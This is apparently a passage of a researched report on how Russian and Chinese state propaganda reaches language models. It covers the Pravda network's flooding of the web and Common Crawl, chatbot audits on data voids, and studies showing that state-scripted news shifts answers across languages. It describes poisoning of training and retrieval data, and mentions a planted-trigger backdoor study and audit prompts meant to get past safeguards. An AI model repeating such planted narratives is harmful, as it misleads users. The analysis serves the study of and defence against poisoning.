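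Estimates of the network's size vary. NewsGuard listed 150 domains in March 2025. About 40 were Russian-language sites named after places in Ukraine, 70 were aimed at Europe and 30 at countries elsewhere, from Niger to Japan. The rest covered themes such as NATO and Donald Trump. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted 87 sites for *Link by link* (2025), while DFRLab reported several hundred. Much of the difference may come from how subdomains are counted, since the network runs many editions under one main address.

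The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or at least 3.6 million a year. It thought this was an underestimate because its sample left out some of the busiest sites. According to Wikipedia's article *Pravda network*, *The Times* counted more than 350,000 articles in over fifty languages in February 2025. The network seems to rely on machine translation. Linguists who looked at its Scottish Gaelic thought the translation system had been trained partly on biblical texts.

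The network mostly republishes posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels and articles from Russian state media, and writes almost nothing itself. Its millions of pages therefore contain far fewer separate reports. A method that removed copies before counting sources would discount most of the pages, if it could recognise translations as copies.

Hardly anyone reads the sites directly. NewsGuard cites traffic estimates of 955 visitors a month for one of the English-language sites, compared with 14.4 million for RT. The network's Telegram channels had 43 followers on average.

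### What its operators want

NewsGuard wrote that it had "confirmed" that the network publishes to influence AI models rather than human readers. Its evidence is circumstantial. The sites publish a great deal but have almost no audience, and Viginum found that they use search engine optimisation to rank highly in search results. NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Dougan has his own fake news sites, and the Pravda network repeats some of his stories. His speech shows that people in Moscow were discussing the idea, but it doesn't show that TigerWeb was acting on it.

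The network also predates ChatGPT. NewsGuard dates its launch to April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out, and ISD dates it to 2014. Its operators can't have started with chatbots in mind, though they may have adopted the goal later. High output and few readers would also fit an attempt to fill search results, or to get RT's articles past European sanctions. Money is another possible motive. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that the people who run Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. An output of three million articles a year would help them do that, even if few people read the articles.

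### Links from Wikipedia and other websites

In March 2025 DFRLab and CheckFirst searched Wikipedia for links to the network. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports 1,907 links on 1,672 pages in 44 languages. Russian Wikipedia had 922 and Ukrainian Wikipedia 580, together almost four-fifths of the total, while English Wikipedia had 133. The links most often led to crimea-news.com, which DFRLab considers the first version of the network.

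DFRLab describes the pattern as strategic and sees signs of coordination across languages, but it didn't identify who added the links. On Ukrainian Wikipedia, many were in articles that cover Russian military losses and call the war an invasion. Kremlin agents would have little reason to improve the sourcing there. Many of the links probably came from ordinary editors who needed a source for a local event and used the first one they found. These links can still do harm, because a model may learn the sentence in the article without learning that its only source was a propaganda site.

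ISD looked at the rest of the web. It found 919 sites outside the network that had linked to a Pravda article between July 2024 and July 2025, then reviewed one page from each of the 303 that published in English:

| How the page treated the Pravda article | Share |
|---|---|
| As a credible source, with no mention of its origins | 81% |
| As Russian, but not as part of an influence operation | 11% |
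| As part of a Russia-aligned operation | 3% |
| Link only in a comment section or similar place | 5% |

More than three-quarters of the pages came from commentary sites, many of which do little editorial checking. But the pages that treated the network as credible also included articles in *The Atlantic*, *Politico* and *Forbes*. ISD sampled only sites that had linked to the network, so the 81% doesn't measure how common such links are in journalism generally. It also doesn't show that 81% of the pages repeated a falsehood, since a writer could have cited a Pravda page for an accurate quotation.

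Search engines treat a link as a sign that a page is relevant and trustworthy, so a link to a Pravda article may help it rank higher, even if the writer is debunking it. Chatbots that search the web may then be more likely to find the article. A developer who judged sources by how many reputable outlets link to them would also rate the network as more reliable than it is.

### Pravda pages in training archives

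A developer can stop a chatbot from retrieving a site by blocklisting it, but training data is harder to fix afterwards. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, describes an audit of the Common Crawl archive.

In November 2024 the archive held 37 articles from the network's main English-language site. A year later it held about 40,000. The site is easy to crawl because it provides a sitemap, a directory of its pages that crawlers can follow, while many reputable news sites don't allow AI crawlers. Common Crawl collects roughly two billion pages in each monthly crawl, so 40,000 pages would make up only about 0.002% of one crawl. They could still matter on subjects that few other sites cover, and perhaps more in languages with less text overall.

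DFRLab then tested whether propaganda in the archive had reached a model. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has had only the first stage of training and continues whatever text it is given. Researchers entered the opening of a known article and checked whether the model could produce the rest.

- **RT.** The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article promoting the false story about American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times during 2023.
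- **Doppelgänger.** This is a long-running Russian operation. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites, Reliable Russian News, but the researchers couldn't get the model to reproduce any of its articles.
- **Glassbridge.** This network of Chinese public relations firms spreads state media under other names. Its pages load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software doesn't run, so the archived copies that DFRLab checked were empty. Press releases on the same sites didn't have this problem, and the model could recite one from a Chinese state broadcaster.

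What reaches a chatbot seems to depend a lot on chance. Glassbridge's web designers kept its articles out of the archive, presumably by accident. The results for RT and Doppelgänger may differ because repeated copies of one article leave a stronger trace than thousands of different pages, or because Meta filtered out the Doppelgänger site. RT's article may also have reached the model through copies on other sites.

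None of this shows that any model has learned from the Pravda network. Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so DFRLab couldn't run the test on them. The model is also about two generations behind current ones, and Meta applies its own filters to what it takes from the web. DFRLab writes that training data "has already been compromised", which the evidence supports for the RT article but not for the Pravda network. Even a model that can complete RT's story from its first sentence may still tell a user that the story is false.

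DFRLab also cites an October 2025 study in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model, but that study was about a planted trigger, so it doesn't show that so few documents can shift a model's opinions.

### Two audits with very different results

Other researchers tested what chatbots tell users, not how propaganda reaches the chatbots. The two most widely cited audits, both from the spring of 2025, seem to contradict each other.

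| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When | Published March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025, published that October |
| Chatbots | Ten | Four (ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2) |
| Questions | 15 false stories, each put in three ways | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Repetition | Once per chatbot | Four times each from Manchester and from Bern |
| Total answers | 450 | 416 |
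| Repeated the falsehood | 33% | 5% |
| Linked to the network | 12% | 8% |

Most of the gap probably comes from how the two teams asked their questions and scored the answers. NewsGuard asked the chatbots about each story in three ways: as an innocent user, with a leading question that assumed the story was true, and as a malign actor trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around safeguards. Two-thirds of its prompts therefore pushed the chatbot towards the false answer.

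One of its questions was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Ukraine's president had not banned Donald Trump's social network, which was never available in Ukraine, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and told the chatbots to begin their answers with yes or no. None of the 32 answers linked to the Pravda network.

Leading questions are a fair test because people who have already heard a false story will often ask about it that way. The malign prompts are less relevant because they test whether a chatbot will write propaganda on request, which it could do without any exposure to Pravda pages. NewsGuard's 33% combines all three styles, so it doesn't measure what an ordinary user would have encountered.

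The scoring differed too. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim "authoritatively or only with a caveat urging caution". Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. The reply "Some outlets report this, but treat it with caution" would therefore count as misinformation for NewsGuard but not for Alyukov and colleagues. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts. NewsGuard has a commercial interest as well, because it offers AI companies a data service for protecting their models against such operations.

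The later audit's timing may have improved the chatbots' results. Five of its questions came from NewsGuard's report, which had been online for almost seven weeks and had attracted press coverage. A chatbot that searched for those stories in April could find a debunking that hadn't existed when NewsGuard ran its tests.

The two audits' results differ mainly on what the chatbots did with the network's claims, and are much closer on how often they linked to its pages. NewsGuard found links to false Pravda stories in 56 of 450 answers, and Alyukov and colleagues found links to the network in 34 of 416.

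The averages also hide large differences between chatbots. The appendices to the study by Alyukov and colleagues show that 28 of the 34 links came from Microsoft's Copilot, which cited the network in 27% of its answers, including all eight answers to each of three questions. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the network. Yet Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a falsehood, though it showed no sign of using Pravda pages.

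Of the 34 answers with Pravda links, only four used them to support a false claim. Ten others presented the network's articles as one side of "conflicting reports", which is false balance. Neither headline figure measures this well. A user who asks whether the Pentagon runs weapons laboratories in Armenia and is told that reports conflict has been misled, even though the chatbot did not confirm the claim.

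### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids, a concept that Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd developed for search engines. When a user asks about a subject that few trustworthy pages cover, the chatbot's search returns whatever there is, which may be only propaganda.

The researchers compared answers to different types of question. Three of the 13 questions were general, such as "Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine?", and reputable outlets had covered them thoroughly. None of the 96 answers to these linked to the network. Five questions were about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as a claim that the Pentagon supervised 13 laboratories in Armenia, and these produced 20 of the 34 links. The other 14 links came from two of NewsGuard's questions. The researchers argue that if the network had influenced the models broadly, its links should have appeared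 across all kinds of questions.

This is good evidence that the network rarely gets into answers on well-covered subjects. It is weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, because flooding can supply the pages that fill data voids. Alyukov and colleagues reply that an operation targeting voids would concentrate on obscure stories, whereas the network translates everything it can find. But a network that copies millions of articles will fill many voids even if it doesn't target them.

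Fabricated stories also create their own voids. Reporters don't write about an event that never happened until the story spreads far enough to need debunking, so at first every page about it comes from people promoting it. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote the March audit, adopted similar language three months later in *AI and Data Voids* (2025), an essay on how propaganda exploits gaps in online information.

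The study is also small, as its authors acknowledge. They wrote the specific questions to match stories found only on Pravda sites, so the results show how chatbots respond when no other source covers a story, but not how often users ask about such stories. Because the chatbots could search the web, the audit can't separate what they had learned in training from what they had just looked up.

### Audits of newer models

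The chatbots in both audits are now out of date. Several groups ran new tests in 2026, and the results still depend heavily on the questions asked.

The largest study, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), had encouraging results. It used software to write questions automatically from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, then put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 responses. Fewer than 10% of answers to the propaganda-based questions agreed with Kremlin narratives, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions. When models presented the Kremlin's perspective, they challenged it more than half the time. They sometimes cited the Pravda network but cited reliable news far more often. Which model did best depended on the measure. Gemini didn't cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's perspective,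 and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it.

Chatbots have improved in NewsGuard's own tests. In August 2026 it worked with the American broadcaster NPR to test how they handled false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse, which matters because people see them without choosing to consult a chatbot.

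An audit by the British think tank Demos was less favourable. Demos tested models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that about 17% of answers endorsed the group's claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate, and 52% rejected them in some way. Some of the models were small or old, so the audit reveals little about the leading products. OpenAI said that its model in the audit had since been retired and was never part of ChatGPT.

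Some much more alarming findings use a broader definition of propaganda. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from the Washington think tank FDD, found that major AI platforms cited propaganda aligned with America's adversaries in most of their answers about international conflicts. The memo counts state-aligned media generally as propaganda, but a chatbot that cites a Russian agency for the Russian government's position may be doing what a careful Wikipedia editor would do.

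The worst results come from a test made up entirely of data voids. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates news sites for disinformation risk, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely mention. GDI reports in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) that both models repeated the contested claim in about 70% of 128 answers.

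The answers counted as having "repeated" a claim varied widely. Asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral, asked eight times, gave answers ranging from "no evidence" to a flat statement that Russia had taken the village. Across the whole test, Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%. Those are roughly 20% and 34% of all their answers, which is still far too high.

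GDI's figures and Greene and Shapiro's can both be right, because current models seem to handle well-covered subjects fairly well but can still fail badly on subjects that only propagandists have covered. How much this matters depends on how often people ask about those subjects. AI companies could estimate that from their usage records, and Alyukov and colleagues have asked them to publish summaries.

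Blocking known propaganda sites may not stop a chatbot from repeating their claims. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and compared 34 pairs of answers, each with one answer produced without the list and one with it. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim was similar, at 10 and 13, but the sample was too small to show whether the list had any effect. One possible reason is that the same claims were available elsewhere. NewsGuard had warned of this in 2025, since the Pravda network copies its stories and the originals stay online when a developer blocks the copies.

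Proportionate neutrality also fails in data voids. If every page a model finds reports that Volnoye has fallen, an answer in proportion to those pages will report it too. A Wikipedia editor could leave the village's capture out of the article until a reliable source covered it, but a model has a user waiting for an answer. A specification could reasonably require a reply like Claude's, which says who makes the claim and that nobody independent has confirmed it. GDI's headline figure counts that reply as a repetition, so a developer who trained a model only to lower the figure might eliminate such replies.

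## State-scripted news in training data and its effect on answers

The Pravda network's operators have to push their articles onto a web where hardly anyone reads them. A government that controls its own country's press is in a much stronger position because it can tell newspapers what to print and stop them from printing anything else. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that this kind of control already affects American chatbots' answers, probably without any government intending it. They base this on six studies, five of them about China.

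The study covers state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government has scripted or curated, whoever publishes it. It uses two collections. The first contains 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had identified as following scripts from the Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department or another central body. Both party and commercial newspapers printed these articles. The second contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought and carries approved news.

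### Official wording on ordinary web pages

The first study measured how often this material appears in CulturaX, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl, which has almost 190 million documents in Chinese. The researchers broke every text into overlapping five-word sequences and scored each pair of texts from 0 (no sequences in common) to 1 (the same sequences in the same proportions). They counted a web page as a match if it scored at least 0.2 against a state-coordinated article. They could use a low threshold because web pages also contain menus and advertisements, which lower the score. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, from each other or from a shared source, and the other judged that 95% did.

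About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese total. Pages about football or the weather matched at about the same rate. Among pages that named political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the name.

The paper reports that documents matching state-coordinated text, 1.64% of the total, are about 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. This exaggerates the gap, because the researchers identified Wikipedia pages by web address and state-coordinated text by wording. When they also searched for Wikipedia's text by wording, 0.13% of documents matched, and the ratio fell to about 12. That is still high, given that the state-coordinated and Wikipedia collections are roughly the same size.

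Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say* includes a quotation describing "the same phrasing moving through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages". A developer who blocked every known state outlet would therefore leave most of this material in place. Removing duplicates wouldn't solve the problem either. CulturaX's creators had already done so, but most matching pages share only some passages with the official article, so they don't look like copies.

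The study doesn't show what OpenAI or Anthropic trained on, since companies apply their own filters to the data they collect. A foreign newspaper that quoted a scripted article at length could also match, so a match isn't always propaganda. But the two collections cover only part of what the Chinese state puts out, and the researchers found a higher match rate when they searched for text from the state news agency Xinhua and the main evening television news.

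### Phrases the models had memorised

Since the companies keep their training data secret, the second study looked for traces of it in what their models could recite. Models can recite only a small part of what they trained on, mostly passages that occurred many times. Waight and colleagues selected the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese pages, and about as many that best distinguished the other pages. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the continuation with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorised if turning the continuation into the real ending took edits amounting to less than 40% of the length.

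The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. Many of the state phrases string together slogans such as the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Four Confidences". The ordinary phrases are a fairly demanding comparison because they include disclaimers that Chinese websites copy from one another, such as a notice that reprinting an article doesn't mean endorsing it. The researchers also checked whether the state phrases were easier to guess and found that their endings were, if anything, less predictable.

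This is good evidence that the commercial models' training data included the official wording. It doesn't show whether the wording came from a party newspaper, a company's website or a critical article that quoted it. A model that can recite a slogan also won't necessarily agree with it when a user asks about Chinese politics.

### Training a model on scripted news

The third study is the only one of the six that changed a model's training and measured the result. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and gave three copies of it further training on different Chinese texts:

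- **Scripted news.** Newspaper articles that followed a government script.
- **Unscripted news.** Other articles from state-controlled newspapers, which the researchers matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length.
- **Ordinary web pages.** Chinese documents from CulturaX of similar length, with anything resembling state-coordinated media removed.

Each copy trained on up to 64,000 documents, and the researchers saved a version after every 6,400. They then trained all the versions to answer questions, using the same examples, almost all in English. They asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether that version's answer or the base model's was more favourable to China. If the extra training had made no difference, each would have been judged more favourable about half the time.

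After only 6,400 scripted articles, the further-trained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents also made the model more favourable, but by less. The paper illustrates the differences with the models' answers to "Is China an autocracy?", which in translation come to this:

| Further training | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, because the central government holds the power |
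| 64,000 ordinary web pages | Yes, with a government led by the Communist Party |
| 64,000 unscripted articles | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid political system |
| 64,000 scripted articles | No, it is a democratic country, and its socialist system reflects "people's democracy" |

The comparison between the two kinds of news is the most useful part because both came from government-controlled newspapers. The extra effect of the scripted articles therefore can't come just from training on Chinese, or on Chinese news. However, the articles were matched loosely, with topics as broad as "local politics", and the scripted ones may have contained more praise of leaders because they covered leaders more.

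Individual answers can also be erratic. When asked whether Chinese local elections are fair, the model trained on unscripted news answered that candidates need government approval, which the base model's answer did not include. The model trained on ordinary web pages answered that the elections were fair and wrongly described China as having a multi-party system.

The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much, and it probably overstates the effect in a commercial model. The researchers acknowledge in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* that models are more influenced by the data they are trained on last, and here the scripted news came after nearly everything else. The effect shrank when the researchers translated the question-answering examples into Chinese, so later training can offset some of it. They got similar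 results, however, with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

The scripted news strongly affected answers in traditional Chinese and Japanese and had a weaker effect in Korean, in line with how much of its writing each language shares with simplified Chinese. It affected English answers less than Chinese ones, which suggested a way to test commercial models without access to their training data. If the models had learned from Chinese state media, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

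### The same question in two languages

For the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 questions in both languages about leaders, institutions and political systems. They translated the answers so that raters could compare each pair in one language without knowing which answer was originally in Chinese. Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese chose the answer that reflected better on its subject. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions.

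The second figure shows that GPT-3.5 wasn't simply more positive about everything in Chinese. But it averages questions that leaned in opposite directions, so language may still have affected answers about other countries. In a larger test judged by language models, the Chinese answers were often more favorable to Russia and North Korea as well. For questions about China, the Chinese answer was judged more favorable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus, and in 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Within each model family, the gap was larger for the bigger or newer model.

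Researchers wrote those questions, and real users might ask different ones. The fifth study therefore took 822 messages that mention Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four models again favoured China more in Chinese.

The researchers' hand-checked sample suggests that only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat started with Chinese politics. Around half of those were requests to write something, such as a school essay, and 30% asked for information or an opinion. The essays may matter more than the questions, because students hand them in and other people read the model's wording without knowing where it came from.

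Neither study can show which answer is better, because the gap would look the same if the Chinese answers were too favorable to the government, the English ones were too critical, or both.

### Thirty-seven countries

If state control of the press is the cause, the gap should also appear in other countries with a controlled press and be absent where the press is free. The sixth study tested this in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of all speakers of their main language, so one government's media policy can dominate writing in that language. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the local language, using about 134 questions per country. They compared the results with scores from the World Press Freedom Index, compiled by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders.

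Local-language answers tended to be more favourable to the government than English ones in the countries where the press was least free. In the freest countries, the two Claude models showed little difference between languages, and the GPT models were somewhat more critical in the local language. Only six countries were in the index's worst category (India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Türkiye and Vietnam), so the result depends quite heavily on a few places.

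Countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways. Some of their languages have very little text online, and a model might give blander and more polite answers in a language it handles poorly. The researchers checked for this by asking about the United States in the same languages. The pattern disappeared, but it should have persisted if politeness explained it. When the researchers asked about China, however, the answers were somewhat more favourable in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Either those countries' media also favour China, or something other than domestic state media is part of the explanation.

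### Why the argument needs all six studies

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their studies is decisive. Each leaves a gap that another partly fills. The first two show that official text is in training data but not that it changes answers. The third shows that it can, but in a small model with an artificial training order. The last three find the expected pattern in commercial products but cannot show its cause. The researchers call their reasoning "inference to the best explanation", which means accepting the explanation that best fits all the evidence.

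Patriotism doesn't seem to explain the pattern. People may write more warmly about their own country, and a model would pick up that warmth without government influence, but the sixth study found no such gap in the freest countries, and people in Norway and Denmark presumably like their countries too. Unusual hostility in the English-language press toward governments like China's doesn't seem to explain it either. The researchers repeated the 37-country comparison with Spanish and then Chinese in place of English, and the pattern held in all but one case (Claude 3 Sonnet, with Chinese as the comparison).

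An effect of later training is harder to rule out. Companies teach their models how to behave mostly after the stage this research examines, and they may do it more thoroughly in English. If that training makes English answers more critical of authoritarian governments but carries over poorly into Turkmen or Chinese, it could produce much of the same gap between languages. The third study shows that state media can cause such a gap, but nobody outside the companies can measure how much of the gap in ChatGPT or Claude comes from state media.

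The researchers expect an institution's influence on models to be strongest where it publishes a great deal, repeats the same phrasing, and writes in a language that has little other text and few speakers abroad. A health ministry can meet those conditions as easily as a propaganda department. In a smaller test covering official vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries, the researchers found signs that public health agencies influence models in a similar way to state propaganda.

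### Newer models

The models in the paper dated from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, led a replication on models that were current when it came out, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All of them still answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English.

Across countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourability in the local language was -0.89, where -1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. A correlation this strong means that press freedom predicts the order of the countries very well, but it doesn't measure how much the answers differ. Messing counts 38 countries, apparently because he includes China, which *Cross-National Audit* plots as an extra reference point beside the original 37.

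The replication also left out any question that a model refused in either language, whereas the original study let the judge compare a refusal with a real answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, refused a third of the cross-national questions and GPT-5.5 refused only 2.5%, so the two models' results come from quite different sets of questions.

Messing reports that newer models complete far more of the memorised phrases, as one would expect of larger models. The size of the increase is uncertain because the test changed. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the new models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to 256 tokens (pieces of text), up from 64 for the old models. The scoring now accepts a match anywhere in the output, so a longer output has more chances to contain one. Comparisons within each model are more reliable, and they still show state phrases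 being completed at least as often as general web text.

Comparing a model's answers across languages can miss a bias that appears in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was more favourable to China than its English one in only 59% of comparisons, but *Model Audit* explains that its English answers were already strongly pro-China, describing the country's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy". The researchers therefore also compared different models' answers in the same language. *Cross-Model Audit* describes how they combined the results into a single scale, much as chess ratings combine the results of many games. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages.

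### Pictures and Taiwan

Chinese developers have to follow Chinese law, so state media in the training data can't fully explain their models' answers. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove "information guidance", the Communist Party's policy of shaping public opinion. A study of models that interpret images makes it possible to examine the effects of language and national origin separately.

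In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine small open models, seven of them Chinese, mostly on politically sensitive photographs. They looked for "state-aligned framing", meaning an answer that advances the government's official account, such as calling the 1989 photograph of a man facing a line of tanks "a military parade". They found it in about 16% of answers to Chinese prompts and about 6% of answers to English ones.

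The effect of language appeared in every model and was about the same size whether or not the model was Chinese. In both languages, the Chinese models also framed things the government's way 1.6 to 3.2 times as often as the non-Chinese models, depending on the judge. This is consistent with the idea that models from different countries share a bias in Chinese-language text and that Chinese developers add further bias. The second part is less certain because the test included only two non-Chinese models.

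State-aligned framing was most common, at 36.5%, when researchers asked the model to introduce a person or event by name, without a picture. The problem therefore seems to come mainly from what the models learned from text. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals became rarer while state-aligned framing became more common. Users can look elsewhere after a refusal, but nothing in a fluent answer shows them that information is missing.

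In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) found that some models leaned further towards Beijing in English than in Chinese. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, put ten questions about Taiwan's status to 17 models in English and in traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. DeepSeek Chat had the largest gap, passing five questions in Chinese and only one in English. Four other models, two of them Chinese, also did worse in English, but only by one or two questions. Several Western models did better in English. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, for example, passed all ten questions in English and eight in Chinese. GPT-5.2 passed all ten in both languages.

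Ko suggests that DeepSeek may have tuned its English answers as propaganda for foreigners, though he calls this speculative. A simpler explanation is that he wrote his Chinese questions in traditional characters, which are used in Taiwan, so the answers may have drawn on Taiwanese sources. Ko expects that simplified characters would produce answers closer to Beijing's position. The result may also be due to chance. DeepSeek's English and Chinese answers differed in outcome on four questions, all in the same direction, and four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight.

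The benchmark doesn't measure neutrality in Wikipedia's sense. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and avoid a list of phrases that included "One China principle". An answer that accurately attributed that principle to Beijing could therefore fail, even though a Wikipedia editor would probably want an article to include that attribution.

### What scripting and censorship each do

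Waight and colleagues describe how governments can combine scripting, which is a form of flooding, with censorship, which is a form of withdrawal. Suppose that 100 Chinese pages call the political system democratic and 100 call it autocratic. If the government adds 100 scripted pages calling it democratic, that view's share rises from 50% to 67%. If it instead deletes 90 of the critical pages, the share rises to 91%. Doing both raises it to 95%.

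Even if a developer found and removed every scripted page, the share would only fall back from 95% to 91%, because filtering can't restore what the censor deleted. In this example, censorship has a larger effect than scripting, but researchers can't count the deleted material because it isn't in the dataset.

None of the six studies isolates the effect of censorship. The training experiment measured the effect of adding documents, so it tested scripting. The ordinary web pages in that experiment also made the model more favourable to China, which could be because censorship affects what people publish or because of what Chinese writers think. The 2021 comparison of systems trained on Wikipedia and on a state-regulated Chinese encyclopedia comes closer to isolating censorship, since censors had restricted only the latter. Scripted articles are also a small part of the Chinese press. In a sample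 of about a million newspaper articles, the researchers classed 5.6% as scripted, and editors wrote the rest themselves, knowing what they weren't allowed to print.

### One rule, different answers

Suppose a company tells its model to give each view space in proportion to its support in reliable sources, whatever language the user writes in. One user asks in English whether China is an autocracy, and another asks in Chinese. If the model estimates that support from its training data in the language of the question, it can follow the rule both times and still give opposite answers, because the sources differ between the two languages. This can happen without anyone at the company favouring either side, and graders who check only the English answers would find nothing wrong.

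The same can happen with other kinds of neutrality. For example, a model that declines to take sides on disputed questions might treat China's political system as disputed when answering in English and as settled when answering in Chinese.

Waight and colleagues point out that a company could hide the gap by translating every question into English or by extensive further training, but that this would remove only a visible symptom. Translation would give Chinese users the English baseline, along with any faults it has. It would probably work well enough for a question about Xi Jinping, because much has been written about him in English. It would work much less well for a question about a provincial official in Turkmenistan, because most published material about that person is likely to be in Turkmen and to have passed a censor.

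## The changing mix of news in web crawls

Waight and colleagues searched for a government's wording wherever it appeared on the web. Another way to measure state media is to list the outlets and count the pages a crawl collected from their sites. This misses copies on other sites, but it covers many countries at once and shows how the mix of outlets changes from one crawl to the next. Li and colleagues used this method to build WorldStateMedia, a dataset of 118 million articles from the state media of 136 countries, released in October 2026.

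The researchers started from State Media Monitor, a database of state and public media companies rated on their funding, ownership and editorial control. They used a language model to generate candidate web addresses for each company's outlets and checked these by hand. They then extracted every matching page from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public training datasets made by cleaning Common Crawl. FineWeb covers English pages from 2013 to mid-2025, and FineWeb-2 covers other languages up to mid-2024.

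Li and colleagues merged State Media Monitor's seven labels into two groups, "controlled" and "independent". State Media Monitor's *2025 State Media Study* (2025) defines the three labels in the controlled group. They cover outlets fully subordinate to the state, public outlets whose content the authorities shape through their governance, and private outlets compromised by dependence on government money.

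This group is much broader than propaganda because the label describes who can influence an outlet, not how often it gets facts wrong. The group includes RT and China's Xinhua, but also Al Jazeera, which English Wikipedia's editors rate as generally reliable. It also includes all of Singapore's English-language state media pages and 98% of Ukraine's.

### What the 93% measures

The rise in the controlled outlets' share of English state media pages, from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, sounds like a flood of government news. But state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages over the same period. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives each group's share of the whole crawl:

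| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled state media | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent state media | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets take up only slightly more of the crawl than in 2013, while independent ones have almost disappeared from it. The 93% doesn't describe news in general, because private newspapers and news agencies mostly fall outside both groups. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it would be better to compare the outlets with news pages than with all pages, but they didn't calculate the outlets' share of news pages.

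The first big jump came in 2016, when the controlled share went from 36% to 60% between two crawls about a month apart. Governments are unlikely to have doubled their English output in a month, so a change in which pages Common Crawl collected seems a more likely cause than the extra controlled content that Li and colleagues suggest. The researchers do warn that changes in the crawl may affect their trends.

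They date the second jump to late 2024, but their crawl-by-crawl figures suggest that it began earlier. The controlled share was 70% at the end of 2023, 81% in the next crawl and 91% by March 2025.

### Publishers who leave

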